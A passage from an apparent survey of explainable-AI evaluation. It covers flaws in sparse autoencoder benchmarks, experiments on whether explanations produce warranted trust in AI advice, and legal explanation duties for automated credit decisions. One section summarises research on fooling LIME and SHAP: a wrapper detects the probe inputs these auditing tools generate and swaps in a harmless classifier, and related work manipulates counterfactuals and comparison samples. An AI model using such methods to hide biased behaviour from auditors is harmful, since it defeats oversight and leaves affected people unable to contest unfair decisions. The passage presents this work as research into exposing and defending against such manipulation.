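Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a different way to satisfy the sparsity target, which they call feature sharding. An autoencoder might learn several features for colour, each responding to it in a different context, instead of a single one. Only one is active at a time, so the description stays sparse. In one autoencoder, a feature for "the" and a feature for possessives such as "whose" were rarely active together, but adding either one to the model's activations had nearly the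 same effect on the model's output.

Zhang and Wang also evaluated more than 600 autoencoders and found that an average over all features can hide problems in the most important ones. They gave a language model a description of a feature and asked it to rank three texts by how active the feature was in each. For the quarter of features with the largest share of total activity, the model got the exact order right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the other features and about 17% by guessing. The gap is small, but it appeared in about two-thirds of the autoencoders. The most active features were also more likely to have near-duplicates. Sparser autoencoders tended to concentrate more activity in a few features, so a developer who increases sparsity may rely more on the features that are hardest to interpret.

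### Whether better scores mean more useful autoencoders

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares over 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight metrics. These include reconstruction, absorption, how well a single feature detects a concept such as sentiment, and performance in practical uses such as making a model forget dangerous biology. The bias-removal test uses a classifier that has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender, and scores an autoencoder by how much of this bias disappears when researchers switch off a few of its features.

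The Matryoshka design learns general and specific features together. For a given sparsity, its reconstructions were slightly worse than those of the leading designs, but it did best on five of the eight metrics. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction, and a language model could describe their features more easily. However, absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. A developer who looked only at sparsity and reconstruction would have missed both Matryoshka's advantage on other metrics and the worsening absorption. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains on these proxies do not reliably lead to better practical performance. They also decline to combine the eight metrics, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

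Some developers still rely on the old proxies. *CASL* (2026), which studies image generators, reports reconstruction and sparsity as indicators of interpretability. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) shows why this is risky. Autoencoders reconstructed the activity of an image model with random weights about as well as the activity of trained models. But when other programs used the features to identify anatomy, the random model's features scored at most 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best features from the two trained models scored about 0.82 and 0.85.

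Most of the metrics in SAEBench are proxies, and some are poor ones. Chanin (2026) audited six of the suite's evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The bias-removal test failed the audit, and so did a related test of whether switching off the features for one profession affects only that profession. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as the autoencoders received more training.

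Chanin also created artificial activations from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to calculate how good each autoencoder really was. One autoencoder, built to match 4,096 of the features perfectly, scored lower on bias removal than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, even at the test's usual setting. With 500 features switched off, better autoencoders tended to score worse.

Both of the tests that failed are among the five metrics on which Matryoshka did best, so the case for that design is weaker than it first seemed. Matryoshka also led on detecting concepts with a few features, a metric that held up better in the audit, where its correlation with true quality ranged from 0.48 to 0.87. But Chanin found that most of the metrics could not reliably distinguish similar autoencoders. On several, retraining the same four variants from a different random start changed which one scored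 highest.

### What the defences block

One defence is to judge explanations on metrics that the developer did not optimise. This catches a method that exploits a quirk of a single formula, as SAEBench did for sparsity and reconstruction. The defence fails if the metrics share a weakness. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper raised two scores at once, and a similar wrapper could raise any score that is computed from recognisably incomplete text. Developers can also start optimising for the new metrics once they are published.

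Another defence is to test explanations on data where the right answer has been planted. Zhou and Shah replaced the labels of film reviews with random ones, then inserted words such as "terrible" or "excellent" to match the new labels. A classifier can be accurate on these reviews only by using the inserted words, so a good explanation should highlight them. An explanation method can't search for the best score directly, because it isn't told which words were planted. Zhou and Shah's search found the inserted words perfectly, as did LIME. When Zhou and Shah instead changed common words throughout the text, such as "a" to "the", the search placed only 54% to 60% of the relevant words at the top, and SHAP did slightly better.

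Planted answers cover only the kinds of behaviour that researchers know how to plant. Chanin's artificial features have no meaning in ordinary language, so they cannot test whether a description of a feature is right. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used concepts that people had labelled in images, and pairs of artificial images that differ in exactly one attribute. Of the metrics they evaluated, only their own reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. These metrics are a useful check against scores that even untrained autoencoders can get, but they cover only concepts that someone has thought to label.

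Retraining after removal is meant to solve the problem of unnatural inputs. Researchers delete the words or pixels ranked most important from all the data, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much accuracy drops. The new model is trained on incomplete inputs, so they are normal for it, and a wrapper around the old model has no effect. But the new model may learn to use something else. If researchers delete the job from every loan application, the new model can rely on the payslip that everyone with a job has. The job will then look unimportant even though the original model depended on it. Singh and colleagues also say that retraining takes a lot of computation and can score a method only on a whole dataset, not on a single explanation.

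Zhou and Shah would prefer to measure whether explanations make a practical difference, for example in finding a model's faults. An improvement in the metric alone would then not count. Chanin cites several such comparisons in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods. For instance, classifiers built on their features performed worse than ordinary ones trained directly on the activations. These results are hard to dismiss, but each applies to one task, and a tool that is poor at classification might still help researchers notice something unexpected. Unfaithful explanations can also help people do better at a task, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system.

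## Whether better explanations lead to justified trust

Zhou and Shah wanted explanations to make a practical difference, and developers most often promise that explanations will increase trust. More trust is good only if the model is reliable, because a loan officer who trusts a bad model will approve some loans that borrowers don't repay.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as a belief that a model will do a particular thing, such as give correct answers, together with a willingness to rely on it at some risk. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, a researcher measures how much people trust a model, makes the model worse, and measures their trust again. If their trust has not fallen, it was unwarranted. For example, people who trust a model because of its polished interface will keep trusting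 it after its predictions get worse, so their trust was unwarranted even while the model was good.

### What a measure would have to record

Suppose two groups of loan officers review the same 100 recommendations from a model, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. One group sees explanation A with each recommendation and the other sees explanation B. The counts are invented:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
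|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 4 | 16 |
| All recommendations followed | 80 | 80 |
| Correct final decisions | 92 | 68 |

Both groups agree with the model 80 times, but the first group makes better decisions than the model and the second makes worse ones. Suppose the model deteriorates until only 40 of its 100 recommendations are right, and the officers follow right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before. The first group would then follow the model 50 times and the second would still follow it 80 times, so only the first group's trust is warranted.

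A complexity score cannot capture this difference, because it depends only on the algorithm and the reader's knowledge. A faithfulness score cannot capture it either, because it measures only how well the explanation matches the model. "Job and savings" is an equally faithful explanation of an approval whether or not the applicant repays the loan.

Even the counts in the table can mislead, since an officer who follows a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, therefore recorded people's decisions both before and after they saw the AI's advice. They used two measures from earlier research:

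*reliance on the AI = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right*

*reliance on oneself = right answers kept / cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong*

Reliance on the AI (accepting its good advice) and reliance on oneself (keeping one's own right answers) should both be high. In the experiment, 274 people identified birds in 12 photos with help from an AI that was right about seven of them. Without explanations, average reliance on the AI was 41.1% and reliance on oneself was 88.8%. When the AI also showed two similar photos with the important pixels highlighted, reliance on the AI was 50.4% and reliance on oneself was 72.7%. People accepted more good advice but also gave up more of their own right answers. Final accuracy was slightly lower with all three kinds of explanation than with none.

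### Experiments with language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, though the reasons may not be faithful. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of these reasons on 308 people, with hypotheses fixed in advance. Each person answered eight difficult questions after seeing answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of which were wrong. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

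| What came with the answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People followed wrong answers so often because the team had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made them more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy still rose by about 3 points, since the effect was larger for right answers. At the same rates, accuracy would rise by about 9 points with a model that is right 90% of the time and fall by about 3 points with one that is right 10% of the time. An experiment with a very accurate model can therefore make explanations look helpful even if they encourage people to accept its mistakes.

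People relied more on correct answers and less on wrong ones when sources were provided, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. The sources were real and mostly relevant, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor ones might make a wrong answer look more credible. People were also less likely to follow a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, against 83.3% for consistent explanations). However, only three explanations contained contradictions, and the team had not planned them, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

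A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), also found that explanations did not help people reject wrong advice. Explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points when the AI gave a single recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

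Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. The participants, in five groups of 25, judged four right answers and four wrong ones. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering.

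| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The reasoning trace and the two-sided arguments led to the same accuracy, but people accepted more wrong answers with the trace. The figures don't fully support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell the difference. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. Those who saw summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People who saw two-sided arguments accepted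 the fewest wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of these, so the difference from no explanation is about seven judgements. Two-sided arguments are promising but need a larger experiment.

### Whether explanations improve a team

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that in almost all the earlier studies where explanations had seemed to help, the model made better decisions alone than people and the model made together. A bank with such a model would have little reason to keep a loan officer in the process. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. The model also did better alone in the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. When a model is this much better than its users, anything that makes them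 agree with it more will probably improve their results.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Participants earned bonuses, but could not get the full amount by just copying the model.

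On the beer reviews, the model was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that most influenced the model reached 88%. On all three tasks, people working with the model did better than either did alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the model's answer and confidence. When the model was wrong, explaining its answer led to worse decisions on the beer reviews and law school questions but better ones on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the model's mistakes there.

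The researchers also added an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. People then followed the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts the model still has to find the right answer to benefit. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the law school results and concluded that the human-AI teams still had substantial room for improvement.

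### Predictions and ratings as substitutes

Experiments on real decisions are expensive, so researchers often test simulatability instead, or ask people which explanation they prefer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) checked whether these substitutes give the same results as real decisions. A simulated AI judged from photos whether the fat content of plates of food was above a certain percentage, and was right 75% of the time. It explained each answer with either photos of four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

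In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content of the food and predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the food themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's answers and its explanations.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging the food | 37% | 63% |
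| Accuracy in judging the food when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The two kinds of explanation would seem to work equally well if researchers only tested how well people predict the AI. Relying on the preferences of people making real decisions would lead researchers to choose the ingredients, which made those people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI but can ignore it when they make their own decision. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

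In this study, unlike in Bansal and colleagues', explanations improved overall accuracy, from 68% to 74%. That was still slightly below the AI's 75%, and the group without explanations had only 19 people.

Casolin and colleagues also had participants predict the AI's answers for four new photos. The explanations that showed similar photos seemed to make the AI easier to predict, but they were also associated with more reliance on its mistakes. Simulatability can therefore improve while reliance becomes less well placed.

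Ratings did no better in the experiments with language models. Kim and colleagues' participants rated how well Theta's explanations justified its answers, giving an average of 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. In Palod and colleagues' study, people found 56.5% of the reasoning traces helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct.

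Buçinca and colleagues mention an even clearer case, in which people trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

### Reading too much into a true explanation

A faithful explanation can also mislead if people draw conclusions it does not support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people perfectly faithful explanations of simple models that predicted the risk of a disease. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that could be determined true or false from the explanation, and another for which the correct answer was "cannot infer".

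One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. The chart showed whether glucose was the most important, but not whether a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk, because the bars did not show the direction of each measurement's effect. Inferring that direction from the chart would be a mistake, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to avoid a similar one with feature attributions.

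| Explanation | Correct about what it settled |
|---|---|
| Map of predictions for two measurements | 85% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% |
| Smallest change that reverses the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

People did worse on the open statements for every kind of explanation. They did best with the smallest change, but even then only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer. People understood the map and the bar chart best, but these were also among the explanations they over-read most. For the bar chart and the model itself, people who over-read the explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits.

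Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are especially easy to misread. This may be true, but the study compared only four kinds of explanation, and each was tested with different statements, some of which may have been more tempting than others. The study does show that people can draw false conclusions from an explanation that is both faithful and easy to understand. To help prevent this, a designer could state next to the bar chart what it leaves out.

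### Whether faithfulness is still necessary

Nobody seems to have shown that an explanation's complexity or faithfulness score predicts how appropriately people rely on a model. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) tested three other scores, which measure how well the highlighted part of an image matches the object in it. Their correlation with the accuracy of people using the highlights was at most 0.22. The correlations covered only images the model had classified correctly, so they could not show whether highlights with better scores help people reject the model's mistakes.

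Defenders of faithfulness can accept these results and reply that faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. One is a model's record, much as people trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The other is its reasoning, which can warrant trust only if a person understands how the model actually reaches its answers and finds the method sensible. An unfaithful explanation cannot provide that understanding, because the model's reasoning could get worse while the explanation stayed the same.

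Many of the experiments did not test faithful explanations. Bansal and colleagues adapted their law school explanations from a test preparation book, and Theta's explanations only had to support its answers. These experiments show that plausible explanations can increase people's reliance on an AI's mistakes, as defenders of faithfulness would expect. Participants also had very little at stake. In Palod and colleagues' study, for example, they earned a bonus of 25 cents per correct judgement. Casolin and colleagues cite five studies in which people used explanations more to check an AI when checking was easy or the reward was higher.

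But some kinds of warranted trust do not require faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. If it made more mistakes, users would see more highlighted punctuation and trust it less, so their trust is warranted even though the highlights are unfaithful. However, such a system would have to detect its own errors, and it could then flag those answers as uncertain instead.

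Faithful explanations may be most useful when a model is confident and wrong. The pneumonia model that Lipton described treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. A confidence figure would not have revealed this fault, but a faithful explanation could have revealed it to a doctor who knew why the asthma patients had survived. Mayne and colleagues' prediction test would not capture this benefit, because an observer could correctly predict that the model will rate the next asthma patient as low-risk without noticing the mistake.

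A direct test would give people equally convincing explanations of the same model, some faithful and some not, and count how many of the model's mistakes they catch. According to Palod and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that people rated answers with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones when they saw each separately. These ratings don't show whether people given genuine explanations would have caught more mistakes.

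## What accountability asks of an explanation

A loan officer needs to know when to rely on a model, but a rejected applicant may want to challenge the bank's decision. To do that, the applicant needs to know which reasons the bank applied to their case, whether it was allowed to use them, and who is accountable for the decision.

The formal measures cover only part of what accountability requires. A complexity score describes the rule, not the applicant's case. A sufficient reason identifies what fixed the decision, but it can be accurate even when the reason is unlawful, as in "We turned you down because of your religion". None of the measures covers who can reverse the decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, describes the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which opaque risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families, and the authorities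 accepted the results because the "computer said so".

### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. In most cases, people can also obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has since interpreted the quoted phrase.

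The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract because a credit agency's automated assessment had rated her unlikely to pay. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to a better explanation, but the agency added nothing, and she was still trying to enforce the ruling when the CJEU gave its judgment more than five years later.

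An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the woman's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, but a firm must still provide an explanation even if its system is complex. The Austrian court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

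An earlier CJEU judgment helps settle who must answer for a lending decision. As Górski explains, a score from an outside agency counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender and the agency could each claim that the other made the decision.

The European Union also has a law specific to loans, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023). When automated processing of personal data plays a part in a credit assessment, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and request a review, even if a person makes the final decision. Lenders must rely on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as religion or health. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

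Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most of the act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act shortly before that date, left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that classify the relevant systems as high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), so it is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 before then. After that, the act will cover older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and Górski concludes that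 the credit directive leaves it no role in credit scoring.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific principal reasons when they refuse credit. A lender cannot just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and a lender may name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how it counted against the applicant.

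None of these laws sets a numerical standard for an explanation, such as a maximum complexity or a minimum faithfulness. The closest is the American advice about four reasons. In the EU, the test is whether the person can understand the decision well enough to contest it, and a score could at most be evidence that they can.

### A ceiling on the complexity score

Lalor and Guo suggest that regulators could fill this gap with their cognitive complexity score, which adds up the mental load of an algorithm's operations for a reader with given knowledge. For example, a regulator could set a maximum score for loan algorithms, calculated for people with a high-school education. A firm would then know which audience it had to satisfy and could test its algorithm before using it. The Austrian agency had no such test, and a court had to establish that its explanation was inadequate. A maximum score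 might also stop a bank from using a rule so long that hardly any of its customers could follow it.

The first difficulty is choosing the limit, because no experiment has shown the highest score at which people with a high-school education can still understand a rule. If the regulator chooses 100, the loan rule passes, since it has three conditions and scores about 54.6. But if the bank wants to accept a pension as an alternative to savings or a guarantor, the fourth condition raises the score to e⁵ ≈ 148. The bank would then have to keep the old rule and go on refusing people it was willing to accept. The rule "approve if the applicant is a man" is the only one of the three that is plainly discriminatory, yet it is the easiest to understand, with one condition and a score of e² ≈ 7.4.

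A bank could also meet the ceiling by leaving the complicated part to an outside agency. The rule "Approve if the agency's score is above 600" scores 7.4 too, however complicated the agency's model is. The phone company in the Austrian case similarly relied on an outside assessment. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count the agency's model as part of the algorithm, and would then have to decide what to count in a neural network. On one of the readings discussed earlier, a network of any depth scores about 17.5, which is lower than the loan rule's score.

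Stating an audience is better than having a rule that ignores the reader, but that audience is still an average. The high-school equivalency exam behind Lalor and Guo's novice group does not show whether someone knows what a guarantor is, and some applicants never finished high school. The ceiling also does not require a bank to show anyone its rule. An applicant told that the bank's algorithm scored 54.6 out of a permitted 100 learns nothing about why the bank turned them down.

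A ceiling could still be useful alongside a duty to publish the rule, as a warning that the published version may be too hard to follow. It cannot replace an explanation of an individual decision.

### One refusal, three explanations

The loan rule's complexity score is the same for an applicant who has a job but no savings or guarantor as it is for everyone the bank approves. The applicant could use the score in an appeal only if the law limited complexity and the bank's rule exceeded the limit. Even then, the remedy would be a simpler rule, which might still deny the applicant a loan.

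An attribution is specific to the applicant, but its values depend on the comparison. The Shapley values for this refusal are:

| Comparison | Job | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with none of the three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone with a job and savings | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Someone with all three | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| The average over all eight combinations | 5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |

The first row is useless to the applicant because the bank would refuse both people, leaving no difference to explain. The second points only to savings. The third leaves out what the applicant most needs to know, though it looks the most informative because it mentions both things they lack.

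Suppose the bank had a stricter rule requiring a job, savings and a guarantor. The applicant's attribution values, measured against someone who has all three, would be the same. Under the actual rule, removing the first of the two missing items changes nothing, and removing the second changes the decision. Under the stricter rule, removing the first changes the decision, and removing the second makes no further difference. Averaging over both orders gives each missing item −1/2 under either rule, so the applicant cannot tell from the attribution whether finding a guarantor would be enough.

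*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale (2017) with the general point that an accurate attribution can still fail as an explanation if it does not help the person affected challenge the decision or get it corrected.

The American rules allow a similar problem. The commentary on Regulation B lets a lender that uses a scoring system choose how to select its reasons for a refusal. One method is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed. Suppose the bank uses the points version of the loan rule, with 1 point each for savings and a guarantor and a pass mark of 3. If nine in ten of those who scored exactly 3 had savings and one in ten had a guarantor, this applicant, who has neither, is 0.9 points below average on savings and 0.1 on the guarantor. If the bank gives only one principal reason,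 it will be savings. The applicant may then spend two years saving when a relative could have signed as guarantor the same week.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the decision: "Either savings or a guarantor would have been enough." It distinguishes the actual rule from the stricter one and gives the applicant something to do. It also gives grounds for appeal. If the applicant had savings in an account the bank overlooked, a bank statement proves the mistake. If the applicant finds a guarantor, applies again with nothing else changed, and is refused again, either the bank has changed its rule or the explanation was false. The CJEU accepted that this kind of information could be sufficient.

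But the counterfactual does not show that the bank was allowed to ask for savings. Górski would also require a justification, an argument that connects the facts of the case to the law and the contract. Górski compares the bank to a judge, who may follow an expert witness's opinion but cannot give "the expert decided" as the whole reason for a judgment. Górski still sees some legal value in technical explanations, because one that reveals a model's reliance on age could help an applicant prove discrimination.

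A true counterfactual can even hide discrimination. Suppose the bank secretly asks only women for savings or a guarantor, and approves every man who has a job. If the refused applicant is a woman, "either one would have sufficed" is still true. Being a man would also have sufficed, and that is the fact she could use in court. A complete list of the changes that would reverse the decision would include it, but the bank writes the explanation and has a strong incentive to list only the first two.

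### When the explainer wants to look good

Most researchers who develop explanation methods assume that whoever runs them wants to find out how the model works, but a bank explaining why it refused an application may instead want to avoid a lawsuit.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a firm could hide a biased model from two of the most popular tools. Both tools run the model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike any real person. The team's method exploits this:

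1. Build a classifier that discriminates, and a second one that uses only harmless information.
2. Train a detector to tell real people's data from the artificial inputs.
3. Use the biased classifier whenever the data look real, and the harmless one otherwise.

Hsia and colleagues' wrapper around a film review classifier works on the same principle, but here the disguise conceals how the model treats people. In one test, the biased classifier predicted reoffending from a defendant's race alone, and both LIME and SHAP correctly identified race as the most important input. After the team added the disguise, real defendants got essentially the same predictions, but the tools usually ranked a meaningless input first. The disguise worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

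Later attacks do not need a detector. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and two of the same colleagues trained models for which the usual search found similarly demanding changes for different groups of people. After a slight alteration to the input, the search found changes up to 20 times less demanding for the favoured group, so a firm could make approval easier for its preferred customers and still look fair to an auditor. In *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023), Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues left the model unchanged and manipulated the comparison group, choosing people who made a sensitive attribute appear less important while the group still looked like a random sample in statistical tests. In the loan example, the bank could reduce the value for the refused woman's sex to 0 by comparing her only with other women.

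Some of these tricks can be detected. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) expose the first kind of disguise by looking for models that behave differently on artificial and real inputs. This check would not catch a biased comparison group, because the model has not changed.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the problem goes beyond any particular attack. A firm can choose the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data, and different choices give different explanations of the same decision. For a complex model, nobody has a correct explanation to check the firm's version against. The firm can therefore pick whichever explanation suits it without lying. An outside examiner with enough access to the model and data to check the explanation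 could test the decisions directly, and would not need the explanation.

This argument is strong against attributions, which can give the refused applicant's savings a value of 0, −1, −1/2 or −7/24, each correct by its own definition. It is weaker against explanations that make a definite claim about the model. "Either one would have sufficed" is false if the bank refuses somebody with a job and a guarantor, whatever method produced the explanation. But an applicant rarely sees other people's cases. *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares this situation to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away and invents a reason. The paper proves that a user who gets a single explanation from a remote service cannot detect such a lie, though two explanations may contradict each other.

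The Austrian case was similar. The woman could suspect the agency's account because her good score did not fit the refusal. If the agency had sent her a bad score and an invented reason, she would have had no inconsistency to point to. The CJEU held that the agency had to explain any difference between the two results. However, only someone with access to the agency's system could confirm that the new explanation was true.

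### Accountability without interpretability

Some researchers would therefore rather check the process than explain the model. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. People often cannot tell from the code what a program will do, and cannot be sure that the firm ran that code. Kroll and colleagues instead propose proving procedural regularity, meaning that the firm fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone.

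A bank could do this in three steps:

1. Before taking applications, it publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule. This works like a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the rule from the commitment and the bank cannot change the rule without being caught.
2. With each decision, it issues a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, run on the applicant's data, gives that decision. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the rule stays secret.
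3. If there is a dispute, a court or regulator can order the bank to open the envelope and can examine the rule.

The bank could not invent a special rule for someone it disliked, or show the regulator a different rule from the one it used. The method works in principle for a large neural network, even if no one understands it, although the proofs take much more computation than the decisions.

But a procedure can be applied consistently and still be unfair. If the bank commits to the rule that requires savings or a guarantor only from women, every proof will be valid. The wrapped classifier would also pass, because the commitment covers the wrapper. An examiner who read the committed rule could find the second classifier and ask why it was there. Kroll and colleagues accept that regularity is only a minimum. They suggest that designers could also prove that a rule has particular properties,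 such as ignoring a protected attribute, though someone still has to choose which properties the law requires.

The same cryptography can support explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a firm ran a version of LIME correctly on the model it had committed to. The firm then could not make up the output, but it might still get a misleading explanation of a disguised model, because the proof establishes only that the method ran as specified.

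Audits can find unfairness that proofs of procedure miss. The paired-application test described earlier would soon reveal the secret rule for women. Edwards and Veale favoured audits of this kind over relying on individuals to use explanations, because most people harmed by a bad decision want something done about it more than they want the algorithm explained.

European regulators now have some of the necessary powers. The European Union's 2026 amendments allow its AI Office to inspect premises, examine records, and order firms to explain their AI systems and provide access to them. Firms can be fined for misleading answers. These powers cover certain systems built on general-purpose models and systems in very large online platforms, with exceptions including some systems from financial institutions. A firm has less freedom to choose a flattering explanation when it answers to an inspector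 than when it writes to a customer, because the inspector can compare the answer with the system.

Defenders of a right to explanation reply that audits and proofs protect applicants as a group, but individuals still need reasons. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases the right on people's interest in being able to act on their own behalf, both by planning how to meet an institution's rules and by holding it to account when it treats them wrongly. The CJEU reasoned similarly that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision about them cannot fully use their right to contest it.

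Suppose a bank's database is missing the savings records of 10 out of 10,000 applicants. The bank applies its rule correctly to the data it holds, so every proof that it followed the rule is valid, and an audit of its decisions is unlikely to detect an error rate of 0.1%. The ten applicants know they have savings, and they could request a copy of their data and find the mistake among dozens of other entries. But they have little reason to look until the bank tells them that having savings would have been enough for approval.
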